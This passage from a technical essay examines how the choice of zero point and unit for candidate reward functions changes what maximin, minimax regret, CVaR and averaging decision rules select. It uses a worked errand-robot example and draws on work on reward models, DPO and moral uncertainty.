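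A designer can also introduce a baseline without meaning to. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual conventions for selecting one reward function from the many that fit an expert's behaviour. The analyst picks an anchor policy and fixes its average reward in each state. If that average is zero, the anchor policy has a return of 0 under every candidate reward function, which makes it the baseline.

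One common convention makes the rewards in each state sum to zero across the actions, so a policy that acts completely at random has a value of zero. A maximin agent with these rewards would act at random unless some plan beat random behaviour under every candidate reward function. Hao and colleagues avoid this problem because they work with a single reward function instead of a set.

A baseline is easiest to defend when its result would be about equally acceptable whichever hypothesis is true. Waiting may meet that condition if nobody needs the robot in a hurry, but stopping a car in fast traffic doesn't.

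### Three reference points in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three ways of setting the zero before they ran their main experiment in Lavaland. Each subtracts a different constant from the trajectory rewards under each sample w.

- The *initial state* version sets the features of the starting state to zero. Staying put then scores 0 under every sample, and the robot tends to remain where it is when it is very unsure about the rewards.
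- The *training feature counts* version subtracts w · φ̃, the reward that the robot would have earned by following the designer's proxy on the training map. The robot's default is then to look for a route with similar features.
- The *log normalising constant* version subtracts log Z(w), where Z(w) adds up exp(w · φ(ξ)) over all possible trajectories ξ. A trajectory's score is then the log-probability that an approximately optimal agent with weights w would have chosen it.

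Subtracting the log normalising constant compares each trajectory with everything else the robot could have done. In the errand example, if we use the three plans in place of trajectories, the constants are about 10.0, 5.1 and 0.1. These are close to the best returns under the three hypotheses (10, 5 and 0) because the highest return dominates a sum of exponentials. After the subtraction, the plans' lowest scores are about −10 for waiting, −4 for the detour and −20 for the shortcut, so the robot takes the detour.

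The training feature counts performed best, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps. Although the test maps contained a new terrain, the robot could usually find a route much like the ones available in training. They expect the right reference point to depend on the situation.

That explanation fits the baseline result. If a familiar kind of route is available, it scores close to 0 under every sample, and a worst-case planner will leave it only for one that nearly every sample scores higher. On a map where every route crossed some lava, the robot would have no such route to fall back on. The comparison was also preliminary and was run on versions of the task that the main experiment reused, so it is weak evidence about which reference point would work elsewhere.

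### The free constant in a reward model

Reward models for language models have the same fault, and it can arise separately for every prompt. Developers usually train these models on pairs of answers, using the *Bradley–Terry model* of human choice. It assumes that a person prefers answer y₂ to answer y₁ with probability

σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))

where x is the prompt, r is the reward and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The free constant for each prompt, C(x), cancels in this formula. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes in a short proof, the likelihood depends only on differences within a prompt.

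Suppose three reward models score two answers to a prompt, giving the first answer 2, 2 and 1 and the second 0, 0 and 4. The first answer has the higher minimum (1 against 0) and the higher median (2 against 0). Subtracting 10 from both of the third model's scores doesn't change how well that model fits the training data, but it changes the minimums to −9 and −6, so the second answer now has the higher minimum.

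The median can fail too. If we add 10 to the first model's original scores and subtract 10 from the second model's, the medians become 1 and 4. The second answer wins again, although two of the three models score the first higher. The first answer's average is higher by a third of a point in every case.

To fix the constants before taking a minimum or a median, Eisenstein and colleagues train each model to maximise

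J(r) − η · E[(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²]

Here J(r) is the average log-probability that the model gives to people's choices, y⁺ is the preferred answer in a pair, y⁻ is the rejected one, and η is a small positive number. (The paper prints a plus sign before η, but the penalty has to be subtracted if J is maximised.)

The penalty pulls the sum of the two scores towards zero. Scoring a pair at 7 and 5 gives a penalty of 144η, while scoring the same pair at 1 and −1 gives none. Both have a gap of 2, so they fit the person's choice equally well. Since J doesn't depend on the constant, even a tiny η is enough to determine it.

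Another baseline puts the zero near the middle of the training answers to each prompt, so a score measures how far an answer is above or below the usual standard. For a prompt that wasn't in the training data, the zero depends on how well the network generalises, and members of an ensemble may still have different zeros.

Other developers have used a reference answer as the baseline. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) notes that earlier work subtracted the score of an answer written by a person or sampled from the language model before reinforcement learning. If each member of an ensemble subtracted its own score for the reference answer and the ensemble then took the minimum, the reference answer would score 0, and another answer would beat it only if every member scored that answer higher than the reference.

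Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, need a zero for a method that has no separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation trains a language model on the comparisons themselves. The trained model π implies a reward for each answer a:

β log(π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)) + β log Z(x)

Here π_ref is the model before training, and β controls how far training may move from it. Z(x) takes too much computation to evaluate, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it acts as the free constant. Barla and colleagues train several models on separate parts of the data. From each model's implied reward, they subtract that model's average over answers to the same prompt in the rest of the data before taking the minimum across models. This average, which sets the zero, is harder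 to define for a prompt with no collected answers.

Reward models trained on absolute labels don't have this problem. If people label each summary as accurate or inaccurate, for example, the labels fix the zero. Eisenstein and colleagues combine such models without adjustment.

### Return relative to the demonstrator

Brown and colleagues tested two choices of zero with BROIL, their linear program that mixes the average with CVaR. One version used each plan's return unchanged. The other subtracted the demonstrator's return under each hypothesis. They call this "baseline regret", although it compares the plan with the demonstrator rather than with the best available plan.

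The test was a small grid of white and red cells, with unknown costs and an exit in the bottom right corner. A single demonstration stayed on white cells until it reached the exit. It suggested that white was better than red, but not how much better. It didn't cover the top right of the grid, where the shortest way out runs through red. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior and used a tail fraction of 0.05.

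With λ at 0, so that only CVaR counted, the first version took a shortcut through a red cell, while the second avoided red completely. As λ increased, the second version tended more towards taking the shortcut. At λ = 1, both versions plan for the mean reward, which also favours a shortcut through red.

It may seem odd that a robot planning for its worst 5 per cent of hypotheses would enter the suspicious cells. A made-up example shows why. Suppose the demonstrator's route and the robot's long route both cross six white cells, while the shortcut crosses two white cells and one red. There are two hypotheses:

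| Hypothesis | Long route | Shortcut | Shortcut minus demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| White costs 10, red costs 12 | −60 | −32 | 28 |
| White costs 1, red costs 15 | −6 | −17 | −11 |

Without a baseline, the first hypothesis is the worst case for both routes because every cell carries a large penalty, so the robot takes the shortcut, which crosses fewer cells. Once the designer subtracts the demonstrator's return, the long route scores 0 under both hypotheses, because the demonstrator incurred the same penalty for white cells. The shortcut's lowest score is −11, so the robot takes the long route.

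In this test, Brown and colleagues compared the policies across the whole posterior, deliberately not picking a true reward function, and each version did well on the measure it was built to optimise. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of zero can decide whether a robot enters the red cells, but not which behaviour is right. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work in reinforcement learning that favours comparison with a baseline when a good one is available. I think that is sensible for red cells that the demonstrator apparently chose to avoid. It is less convincing for ground that the demonstrator never came near, because staying off it may have been an accident.

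### Minimax regret

*Minimax regret* removes translation without singling out one plan as the baseline. It picks the plan whose largest regret, or shortfall from the best available plan under the same hypothesis, is smallest:

regret of π under R_i = V_i* − u_π · R_i

Here V_i* is the return of the best plan for R_i. A constant added to every return under R_i raises both terms equally, so it cancels.

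Regan and Boutilier (2012) apply the rule to uncertain rewards in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*. They say that Savage suggested it but didn't endorse it. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) describes it as a common rule for making decisions without probabilities, which researchers had only recently applied to uncertainty about preferences.

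For the errand, the best returns under the three hypotheses are 10, 5 and 0, which gives these regrets:

| Plan | H1 | H2 | H3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wait | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| B: detour | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| C: shortcut | 0 | 3 | 20 | 20 |

The robot takes the detour. Whichever hypothesis is true, no other plan could have done more than 4 points better.

The robot can improve on this guarantee by randomising. If it takes the shortcut with probability p and the detour otherwise, its expected regret is 4(1 − p) under H1, 3p under H2 and 2 + 18p under H3. As p rises, the first falls and the third grows. These two are equal at p = 1/11, so the best mixture takes the detour ten times as often as the shortcut, and its largest expected regret is about 3.6.

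The same mixture is among the best plans for an agent that averages with probabilities of 9/11 on H1 and 2/11 on H3. For maximin with the original zeros, the corresponding prior put all the probability on H3. So minimax regret is much less pessimistic here, though its corresponding prior still makes ruin more than three times as likely as the designer thinks.

Regan and Boutilier point out that regret penalises a plan under a hypothesis only if another plan would do better under that hypothesis. Suppose we add a hypothesis H4, under which waiting and the detour return −50 and the shortcut returns −49. Maximin now selects the shortcut because its worst return is one point higher, despite the loss of 20 under H3. The regrets under H4 are only 1, 1 and 0, so minimax regret selects the same plan as before.

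In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in worst-case training when the uncertainty is about the environment. In their example, a mouse trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is usually in the top left corner may learn to go to the corner instead. Training for the average return permits this mistake if mazes with the cheese elsewhere are rare enough. An adversary that looks for high regret will choose exactly those mazes, because the mouse could have done much better in them. An adversary that looks for low return may choose a maze in which no mouse can do well, where the mouse learns very little from training.

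They prove that a policy close to the minimax-regret optimum is also close to optimal in any mix of the mazes. In their experiments, regret-based training was more robust, though not perfect. But one policy can have zero regret in all of their mazes because the mouse can see which maze it is in. The errand robot can't see which hypothesis is true, so its largest regret is at least 3.6 and it has no comparable guarantee.

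### Computing regret and asking questions

For a short list of hypotheses, minimax regret is almost as easy to compute as maximin. The agent solves one ordinary planning problem for each hypothesis to find V_i*. It then solves the linear program from apprenticeship learning, with V_i* in place of the expert's return.

Regan and Boutilier tackle the harder case where the designer knows only upper and lower bounds on each reward. The set of hypotheses is then infinite, so their algorithm builds up a short list. It finds the best plan against the current list, then searches for the reward function and rival plan that would cause that plan the most regret, and adds them to the list. It stops when the search finds no greater regret than the list already produces. The search is slow because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state, and they could solve it exactly only for small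 problems. An approximation had an average error well under 10 per cent. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) also describes the general problem as intractable.

The experiments used regret mainly to choose questions. The agent asks whether the reward for some action in some state is at least b, where b is halfway between the current bounds on that reward. It asks about rewards that are uncertain and that either its own plan or the rival plan would often collect. On 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, it needed fewer than 100 questions on average to prove that its plan was optimal. The total width of the bounds was then still about 68 per cent of its starting value, so most of the remaining uncertainty didn't affect the choice of plan.

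An agent that used maximin for both its plans and its questions did worse. In a larger task, dividing computing resources between two servers, it asked about 68 per cent of the unknown rewards, while the regret-based agent asked about 12 per cent. After the first few questions, the regret-based agent even had the better worst-case return, because its questions were more useful. This is good evidence for using regret to choose questions, but weaker evidence for using it to choose the final plan, because the comparison didn't include an agent that averaged over the candidate reward functions. Such an agent should do well in the random problems, where the true rewards were drawn at random.

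### Missed gold and unused plans

Minimax regret can lose the caution that makes maximin attractive. Suppose crossing unfamiliar ground is worth either 8 or −8, and going around it is worth 0. Crossing has a regret of 8 if the ground is bad, and going around has a regret of 8 if the ground is good. The two plans tie because the rule counts a missed gain as much as an equal loss. A designer who wants the robot to stay off unfamiliar ground would do better with maximin and a baseline that avoids it.

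A more general objection is that a plan's regret depends on which other plans are available. Suppose the errand robot gets a faster motor, which lets it sprint across the ground (plan D). Sprinting returns 30 if the ground is harmless, 0 if crossing is mildly bad and −400 if it is ruinous. The best return under H1 rises from 10 to 30, and the regrets become:

| Plan | H1 | H2 | H3 | Largest regret |
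|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wait | 30 | 5 | 0 | 30 |
| B: detour | 24 | 0 | 2 | 24 |
| C: shortcut | 20 | 3 | 20 | 20 |
| D: sprint | 0 | 5 | 400 | 400 |

The robot now takes the shortcut, and no mixture of plans does better. It switched from the detour because sprinting became an option, even though it never sprints and the shortcut loses 20 points if crossing is ruinous. Its other plans and its beliefs about the ground haven't changed. As Ellsberg observed, minimax regret violates Savage's ranking postulate because its ranking of two plans can depend on whether a third is available.

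With a fixed baseline, adding plan D would not change the scores of A, B and C. But the designer has to choose that baseline, and under maximin the choice can determine which plan is chosen. Defenders of regret can reply that the list of available plans is at least a fact about the robot and its surroundings, whereas the zero of a reward function is only a convention. I think this reply is fair when the list is complete. It is weaker when a planner searches only some of the possible plans, because the regrets then depend on which ones it happened to find.

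Using regret also doesn't fix the scale of returns under each hypothesis. Doubling every return under H1 doesn't change the preferences it implies, but it doubles every regret under H1 and can change the robot's choice.

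## Where to set the unit: putting hypotheses on one scale

Suppose the designer multiplies every return under H3 by 10. Ruin now subtracts 200 points instead of 20, and the detour subtracts 20 instead of 2. Under H3, waiting still ranks first, the detour second and the shortcut last, and the gap between the detour and the shortcut is still nine times the gap between waiting and the detour. A ranking of plans does not determine this factor, the *scale*, even if the ranking also includes gambles between plans.

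Adding a constant to all of a hypothesis's returns doesn't change which plan has the highest average, but rescaling them can. With H3's returns multiplied by 10, the shortcut averages −1.7 and the detour 4.55, so the robot switches from the shortcut to the detour. Any factor above about 3.1 has the same effect. The average depends only on the product of each hypothesis's probability and its returns, so multiplying the returns by 10 has the same effect as multiplying the hypothesis's weight by 10. Carefully setting H3's probability to 0.05 therefore doesn't control its influence on the choice if its unit is arbitrary.

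Minimax regret has the same weakness. If the designer multiplies H3 by 0.1, the shortcut's regret under H3 falls from 20 to 2. The shortcut's largest regret is then 3, compared with 4 for the detour, so the robot switches to the shortcut.

Maximin's choice can also depend on how each hypothesis is scaled. It picks waiting at any scale in the original table only because waiting scores 0 under every hypothesis, and multiplying 0 changes nothing. Adding 25 to every return under H3 makes maximin pick the detour, and then dividing H1's returns by 10 makes it pick the shortcut.

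Observing people's optimal behaviour doesn't reveal the scale of their reward functions either. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) considers an agent that acts for several people with different reward functions. If the agent plans for the sum of these functions, doubling one person's function can change the plan. But that person's own best plan stays the same, so no record of their optimal behaviour could show which version was correct.

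### A unit from human error

An expert's mistakes can set the unit. In Bayesian IRL, the odds that the expert chooses the better of two actions depend on the difference between the actions' values multiplied by α, the confidence placed in the expert. Skalse and colleagues prove that if α is known, such behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and a redistribution of reward among the states an action can lead to, neither of which changes the scale.

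The size of the reward difference then depends on α. Suppose that 88 per cent of the time, people who know some ground is easily ruined wait instead of crossing it. The odds of waiting are about 7.4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2, so waiting is better by 2 points if α is 1 and by 20 points if α is 0.1.

If α is wrong by the same factor under every hypothesis, the choice stays the same under all of the rules, because every return is multiplied by the same number. The error can change the choice when α varies. People are probably more careful around dangerous ground, for example. If they are four times as consistent there, a model with a single α will turn a true −20 into −80, which is enough to make a robot that averages over the hypotheses take the detour instead of the shortcut.

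Consistency may also be a poor measure of importance. A shopper will almost always buy an item for £10 rather than pay £11 for it next door, though the pound hardly matters, but may waver for weeks between two houses. The model would assign a large difference in value to the first choice and a small one to the second.

Even if the errand robot has only a record of choices on familiar ground, that record can give the three hypotheses a common unit, because all three assign about the same penalty to a minute's delay on a dirt path. The −20 still has to come from the prior, but the designer who writes it can state it in that unit.

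### Three normalisations

Without such a record, a designer can take the unit from the hypothesis's own returns. Let X be a plan's return under one hypothesis, and let the best, worst, mean and standard deviation refer to the returns of all available plans under that hypothesis. Three *normalisations* have had most of the attention:

- Range: (X − worst) / (best − worst)
- Mean-to-best: (X − mean) / (best − mean)
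- Equal variance: (X − mean) / standard deviation

An averaging robot needs only the denominators. For maximin, CVaR and quantiles, the numerators matter too, because they set the zero. (A hypothesis that gives every plan the same return makes all three denominators zero, but it can't favour any plan, so the designer can drop it.)

Under range normalisation, the errand becomes:

| Plan | H1 | H2 | H3 | Lowest |
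|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wait | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B: detour | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| C: shortcut | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Maximin now picks the detour. Range normalisation gives the best plan under each hypothesis a score of 1, so a plan's regret is 1 minus its score, and maximin and minimax regret always agree. An averaging robot still takes the shortcut, as it does under the other two methods.

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed the range method for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. His rule treats the best available act as equally good under every theory and the worst as equally bad. Armstrong compares the methods in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* and calls this one the dumbest, but finds that it has the best formal properties. For example, it ignores duplicates. Suppose the robot's software lists four versions of the shortcut that differ only in which lights are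 on. Range scores stay the same because the best and worst returns do. But the mean return moves towards the shortcut's return, so a maximin robot that uses mean-to-best scores switches from the detour to the shortcut.

Even so, Armstrong is most drawn to mean-to-best. The mean is what an agent would get on average by picking a plan at random, and the best is what it would get if it knew the hypothesis was true, so the gap between them is the most it can gain by planning. He sees no comparable reason to care about the worst plan.

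Mean-to-best normalisation, which sets the unit to the gap between the mean and best returns, treats good and bad surprises differently. Suppose that under one hypothesis nine plans return 0 and a tenth, which crosses lava, returns −10. The mean is −1 and the best is 0, so the unit is 1 point. Under another hypothesis, the nine plans still return 0, but the tenth finds gold and returns 10. The mean is 1 and the best is 10, so the unit is 9 points. After normalisation, the 10-point loss from lava counts nine times as much as the 10-point gain from gold. A designer might want that much caution, but it would be better to choose it openly than to get it from a convention about units. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord reject the method for this asymmetry in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*.

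### The case for equal variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues start from the principle of *equal say*, that equally probable theories should have equal influence over what an agent does. They think range normalisation fails this test badly. In their example, Sophie gives 99 per cent of her credence to a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1 per cent to an absolutist theory that sorts acts into forbidden and permitted. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. Under range normalisation, the lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so Sophie should tell the truth, even if her credence in the absolutist theory were only 0.000001 per cent.

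They define equal say in two ways, the first of which is geometric. Each hypothesis is a point whose coordinates are the returns of the available plans. With only the detour and the shortcut available, H1 is at (6, 10) and H3 is at (−2, −20). A hypothesis on the diagonal gives both plans the same return, so it has no influence on the choice. H1 is 2.8 units from the diagonal and H3 is 12.7, so H3 has 4.5 times the influence. With any number of plans, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the hypothesis's returns, so giving all the hypotheses equal variance puts them equally far from the diagonal.

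The argument relies on ordinary straight-line distance. If distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate, the same reasoning supports range normalisation. If it means the sum of the differences, the reasoning supports a method based on the average distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that geometry alone can't decide between the three.

Their second argument treats probability as voting power. They suppose that we don't know how probability will be divided among the hypotheses, and that we then add a tiny amount to one of them. They require that this improve the expected choice, measured by that hypothesis, by the same amount whichever hypothesis receives it. Only giving the hypotheses equal variance meets this requirement. If they counted only the chance of changing the choice, and not how much the change was worth, they would arrive at a different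 method, which equalises the average gap between two randomly chosen options.

Armstrong has a serious objection to equal variance. If two plans return 0 and 1, the variance is 0.25. Suppose the robot also sees a passing bird, which is equally likely to be red or blue, and whose colour doesn't matter to anyone. The robot can now choose one plan for red and another for blue, so it has four plans, with expected returns of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The variance falls to 0.125, while the best, worst and mean returns do not change. If the birds appear only on dry days, a hypothesis whose stakes lie mainly in dry-day decisions gains weight against one whose stakes lie in wet-day decisions. The designer would have to decide which observations to leave out, and that decision would affect the robot's plan.

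Developers of language models have adopted a version of equal variance for practical reasons. They often train a model on several rewards at once. A common method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt, adds up each answer's rewards and compares the totals within the group. A reward with a high variance can then dominate the total, whatever weights the developer intended (*Decomposer*, 2026). In a worked example in *CorrGRPO* (2026), one of three rewards accounts for about 91 per cent of the sum that GRPO uses to scale its training signal.

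*GDPO* (2026) subtracts each reward's mean within the group and divides by its standard deviation before adding the rewards. This needs only a sample of answers, whereas range normalisation requires solving two planning problems for each hypothesis to find the best and worst plans. But equal variance doesn't guarantee equal influence. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that positively correlated rewards reinforce one another in the sum. If two of three rewards are copies and the third is independent, the total's covariance with each copy is twice its covariance with the third. A posterior avoids this problem for exact copies, because two copies of one hypothesis split its probability between them.

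### What someone would pay

Armstrong's *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* describes most of these methods in terms of what someone certain that one hypothesis is true would pay to control the robot. The range is the most they would pay to take over from an enemy who always picks the worst plan, and mean-to-best is the most they would pay to take over from a random process. Each method makes its own price equal across the hypotheses.

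This makes the assumptions easier to judge. An errand robot isn't about to be taken over by an enemy who wants to do as much damage as possible, so basing the unit on that possibility is odd. A takeover by a random process is not much more realistic. Equal variance can't be interpreted this way because it depends on the squares of the returns, so its justification has to come from the arguments about equal say.

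### A plan that nobody would choose

All three methods depend on the list of available plans. Suppose the robot can also spend the day driving back and forth over the ground (a new plan D, not the sprint discussed earlier). This wastes time if the ground is harmless and wrecks the ground if H3 is true. Its returns are −5, −20 and −2,000 under H1, H2 and H3. Plan D is worse than waiting, the detour and the shortcut under every hypothesis, so no sensible rule would choose it.

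Adding D changes the range-normalised scores:

| Plan | H1 | H2 | H3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wait | 0.33 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.33 |
| B: detour | 0.73 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.73 |
| C: shortcut | 1 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| D: drive back and forth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximin now picks the shortcut. Its loss of 20 points under H3 is small compared with the loss from driving back and forth all day, so its score there rises from 0 to 0.99. D would not affect minimax regret with the original returns, because it is not the best plan under any hypothesis.

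Mean-to-best has the same fault. Before D is available, the lowest scores of the first three plans are −1.14, 0.14 and −1.73, so it picks the detour. With D available, they are −0.38, 0.45 and 0.64, so it picks the shortcut. Equal variance still picks the detour, but narrowly, with a lowest score of 0.57 against 0.53. If D returned −1 under H1 instead of −5, equal variance would pick the shortcut too.

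The example is fairly realistic, because a planner's list contains every policy the agent could follow, including the most destructive. Under a hypothesis like H3, the worst policy is extremely bad, so range normalisation gives all the sensible plans similar scores near the top of the scale. The hypothesis under which caution matters most then has the least influence on which sensible plan the robot chooses.

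Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would normalise over all the decisions an agent might face, not separately within each one. Plan D would then count from the start, so its appearance on a particular day's list would not change the scale. This also prevents the cycles that can arise when each decision is normalised separately. In that case, with only two plans to choose from, all three methods give every hypothesis the same gap between them, so averaging becomes a vote weighted by probability. If three equally likely hypotheses rank plans J, K and L in the orders JKL, KLJ and LJK, the agent will choose J over K, K over L, and L over J.

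Normalising over all decisions also allows some decisions to matter more than others under a given hypothesis, which the narrower version rules out. If the stakes under H3 were rescaled for each choice, they would be as high when the robot steered around a puddle as when it crossed the ground. But to normalise over all decisions, the designer needs to know which decisions the robot will face and how likely each one is. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that this would often be impractical, and say they are describing the right choice, not a procedure for finding it, though a robot does need such a procedure.

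Armstrong's *Best utility normalisation method to date?* deals with plan D more directly by replacing the random plan with a *random dictator*, which draws a hypothesis according to its probability and follows the best plan for that hypothesis. D isn't the best plan under any hypothesis, so it doesn't affect the unit, and neither do duplicates.

In the errand, the random dictator takes the shortcut with probability 0.80, takes the detour with probability 0.15 and waits with probability 0.05. Its returns are 8.9 under H1, 2.35 under H2 and −16.3 under H3, which fall short of the best returns by 1.1, 2.65 and 16.3 points. The method rescales the hypotheses to make these shortfalls equal. A point under H1 therefore counts about 15 times as much as a point under H3, even though H1 is already 16 times as likely. Armstrong recognises this double counting as a fault, and says that the obvious fixes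 make the result jump as probabilities change. If the designer also uses the random dictator's returns as the zeros, a maximin robot takes the shortcut, because it is compared with a process that usually takes the shortcut.

### A shared good as the unit

A comment on Armstrong's post proposes setting the unit independently of the list of plans, by giving one dollar the same value under every theory. The main advantage is that bizarre plans like D no longer affect the unit.

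The errand robot could use parcels as its unit. Suppose delivering one is worth 5 points under H1 and H2 but only 0.5 under H3. Measured in parcels, the shortcut returns 2, 0.4 and −40, and the detour returns 1.2, 1 and −4. H3's returns are now ten times as large relative to the others as they were before, and an averaging robot takes the detour. If a parcel were worth 5 points under all three hypotheses, the returns would have the same proportions as in the original table.

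This unit works badly when the good is worth little under some hypothesis. If a parcel were worth 0.005 points under H3, ruin would count as a loss of 4,000 parcels, and almost every choice would depend on H3. The commenter recognizes this problem and suggests using a broad basket of resources instead. Armstrong adds that the value of one more dollar depends on how many dollars have already been spent, so two nearly identical utility functions can get very different weights.

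The choice of good can also determine in advance which theory wins. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of average utilitarianism, which judges a population by its average wellbeing, and total utilitarianism, which judges it by the sum. If the designer assumes the two theories agree about worlds with one person, the stakes in a world of billions are enormous for total utilitarianism and tiny for average utilitarianism, so total utilitarianism nearly always wins. If the designer instead assumes they agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism nearly always wins.

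This problem is easier for robots because hypotheses about one errand usually agree on most things, such as the value of a minute or a delivered parcel, and disagree about one kind of terrain. A unit based on what they agree on is hard to call biased, but this choice becomes less convincing as the hypotheses differ more about what matters.

### Whether any fact fixes the comparison

Some philosophers deny that there is a correct unit to find. Jennifer Carr describes the worry in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*. Suppose only happiness has value under one theory, and only virtue does under another. Neither theory contains an exchange rate between happiness and virtue, because each assigns one of them no value. Averaging the theories' numbers would then be like averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius. John Broome thinks most theories of value are incomparable in this way,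 and concludes that expected value can rarely help people who are uncertain about value.

Carr is more hopeful than Broome. She calls this the "easy" problem, assumes it has a solution and surveys the candidates, though she grants that each faces significant objections. Jacob Ross and Christian Tarsney look for something on which theories agree, much like the parcel. MacAskill compares value to electric charge. Physicists can choose any unit for charge, but one object can have more charge than another whatever the unit, and he thinks facts of the same kind underlie comparisons between theories. The analogy shows how the sceptics could be wrong, but a designer can't use it to choose a number.

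Carr proposes that the agent set theories aside and assign probabilities to different estimates of how much better one option truly is than another, whichever theory is right. These estimates share a unit because they all concern the same quantity.

Aboodi (2022) replies in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison* that the problem comes back when the agent has to produce the estimates. He imagines a diner who can't decide whether eating fish is permissible. One value function comes from a blog by Peter Singer and another from a manuscript by the philosopher W. D. Ross. The diner can call them two estimates of the true value, but has no basis for deciding how many of Singer's points equal one of Ross's.

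Another diner in Aboodi's paper builds both functions herself. If animal suffering hardly matters, she assigns 1 to eating the fish and −1 to avoiding it. If it matters as much as human suffering, avoiding the fish is still −1, because her own disappointment is the same, but eating it is −6. If she considers the two views equally likely, eating the fish averages −2.5 and avoiding it averages −1, so she avoids it. Aboodi argues that her comparison is justified because she kept the same unit in mind for both functions.

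The original errand table can be justified in the same way if one designer wrote all three columns and meant the same thing by a point in each, but not if the columns came from different sources, as in the first diner's case. For that situation, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that the agent still has to act even if no fact settles the comparison, and that a principled convention is better than an arbitrary one. But under such a convention, the average no longer estimates how good a plan is, and a guarantee of "at least 5 points" loses most of its meaning.

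A designer who accepts the sceptics' view can use ranks instead. The Borda count, a voting rule, gives the top plan of three 2 points, the next 1 and the last 0. When these points are weighted by the posterior, the shortcut scores 1.75, the detour 1.15 and waiting 0.10. Adding plan D gives each of the others one more point under every hypothesis, so their order stays the same.

A planner has too many policies to rank one by one, so Alamdari and colleagues measure a policy's rank under a reward function by the share of all policies, including randomised ones, that it beats. They calculate this share as a volume in the space of state-action frequencies. Finding the best policy by Borda count is still computationally hard, but their integer programs were practical in their experiments. The larger problem is that this method ignores how much better or worse one policy is than another. Ranks would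 treat ruin at −20 and ruin at −2,000 identically as long as the shortcut came last, and Carr objects that voting methods of this sort discard strengths of preference that matter in many theories.

The table shows what happens when the designer changes only one hypothesis. CVaR uses a tail fraction of 0.20 and the quantile objective uses 0.10.

| Rule | Can adding a constant change the choice? | Can multiplying by a positive factor change it? | Example of a change in scale |
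|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | No | Yes | H3 × 10: shortcut to detour |
| Maximin | Yes | Yes | H1 × 0.1, after adding 25 under H3: detour to shortcut |
| Quantile | Yes | Yes | H2 × 10: detour to shortcut |
| CVaR | Yes | Yes | H3 × 10: detour to waiting |
| Minimax regret | No | Yes | H3 × 0.1: detour to shortcut |
| Borda count | No | No | None |

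## How one extreme hypothesis can decide the plan

Maximin compares plans by their lowest return across the candidate reward functions and ignores how probable each candidate is. A hypothesis in the set therefore has the same effect on the choice whether its probability is one in a billion or close to one.

Suppose the designer of the errand robot adds a hypothesis, H4, under which delay is ruinous, perhaps because the parcel contains medicine. (This H4 differs from the H4 used earlier to illustrate regret.) The designer gives H4 a probability of 0.001 and lowers H1's probability by the same amount.

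| Plan | H1 (0.799) | H2 (0.15) | H3 (0.05) | H4 (0.001) | Lowest return | CVaR (q = 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | −50 | −50 | −0.25 |
| B: detour | 6 | 5 | −2 | −40 | −40 | 3.0 |
| C: shortcut | 10 | 2 | −20 | −30 | −30 | −3.7 |

Maximin now picks the shortcut instead of waiting. The shortcut returns 20 points more than waiting under H4 and 20 points less under H3, but H3 is fifty times as likely. So maximin isn't reliably cautious, because it guards against the hypothesis with the lowest returns, and the plan it picks may be the most dangerous one under every other bad hypothesis.

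CVaR at q = 0.20 still picks the detour, because H4 makes up only 0.5% of the tail. The robot would keep taking the detour until H4's probability rose above about 0.10.

Critics usually complain that maximin is too timid. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) argued that it leads to absurd decisions. He was criticising John Rawls, who thought that people would use maximin to choose principles of justice if they didn't know their own place in society. In Harsanyi's best-known example, a New Yorker has to choose between a dull job at home and a much better one in Chicago. The better job requires a flight, and the plane might crash, so maximin recommends the dull job however unlikely a crash is. H4 shows that the same indifference to probability can make an agent reckless.

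Minimax regret ignores probabilities too. With H4 in the set, the largest regret is 10 for the detour and 20 for each of the other two plans, so the robot takes the detour. If the returns under H4 were three times as large, the largest regrets would be 30 for the detour, 20 for the shortcut and 60 for the third plan, so the robot would take the shortcut.

CVaR has the same problem when q is very small. As q falls from 1, the robot moves from the shortcut to the detour and then to waiting, as a designer would expect. But when q drops below 0.006 it goes back to the detour, and below about 0.0016 it takes the shortcut again, because by then H4 makes up most of the tail.

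### The number of samples

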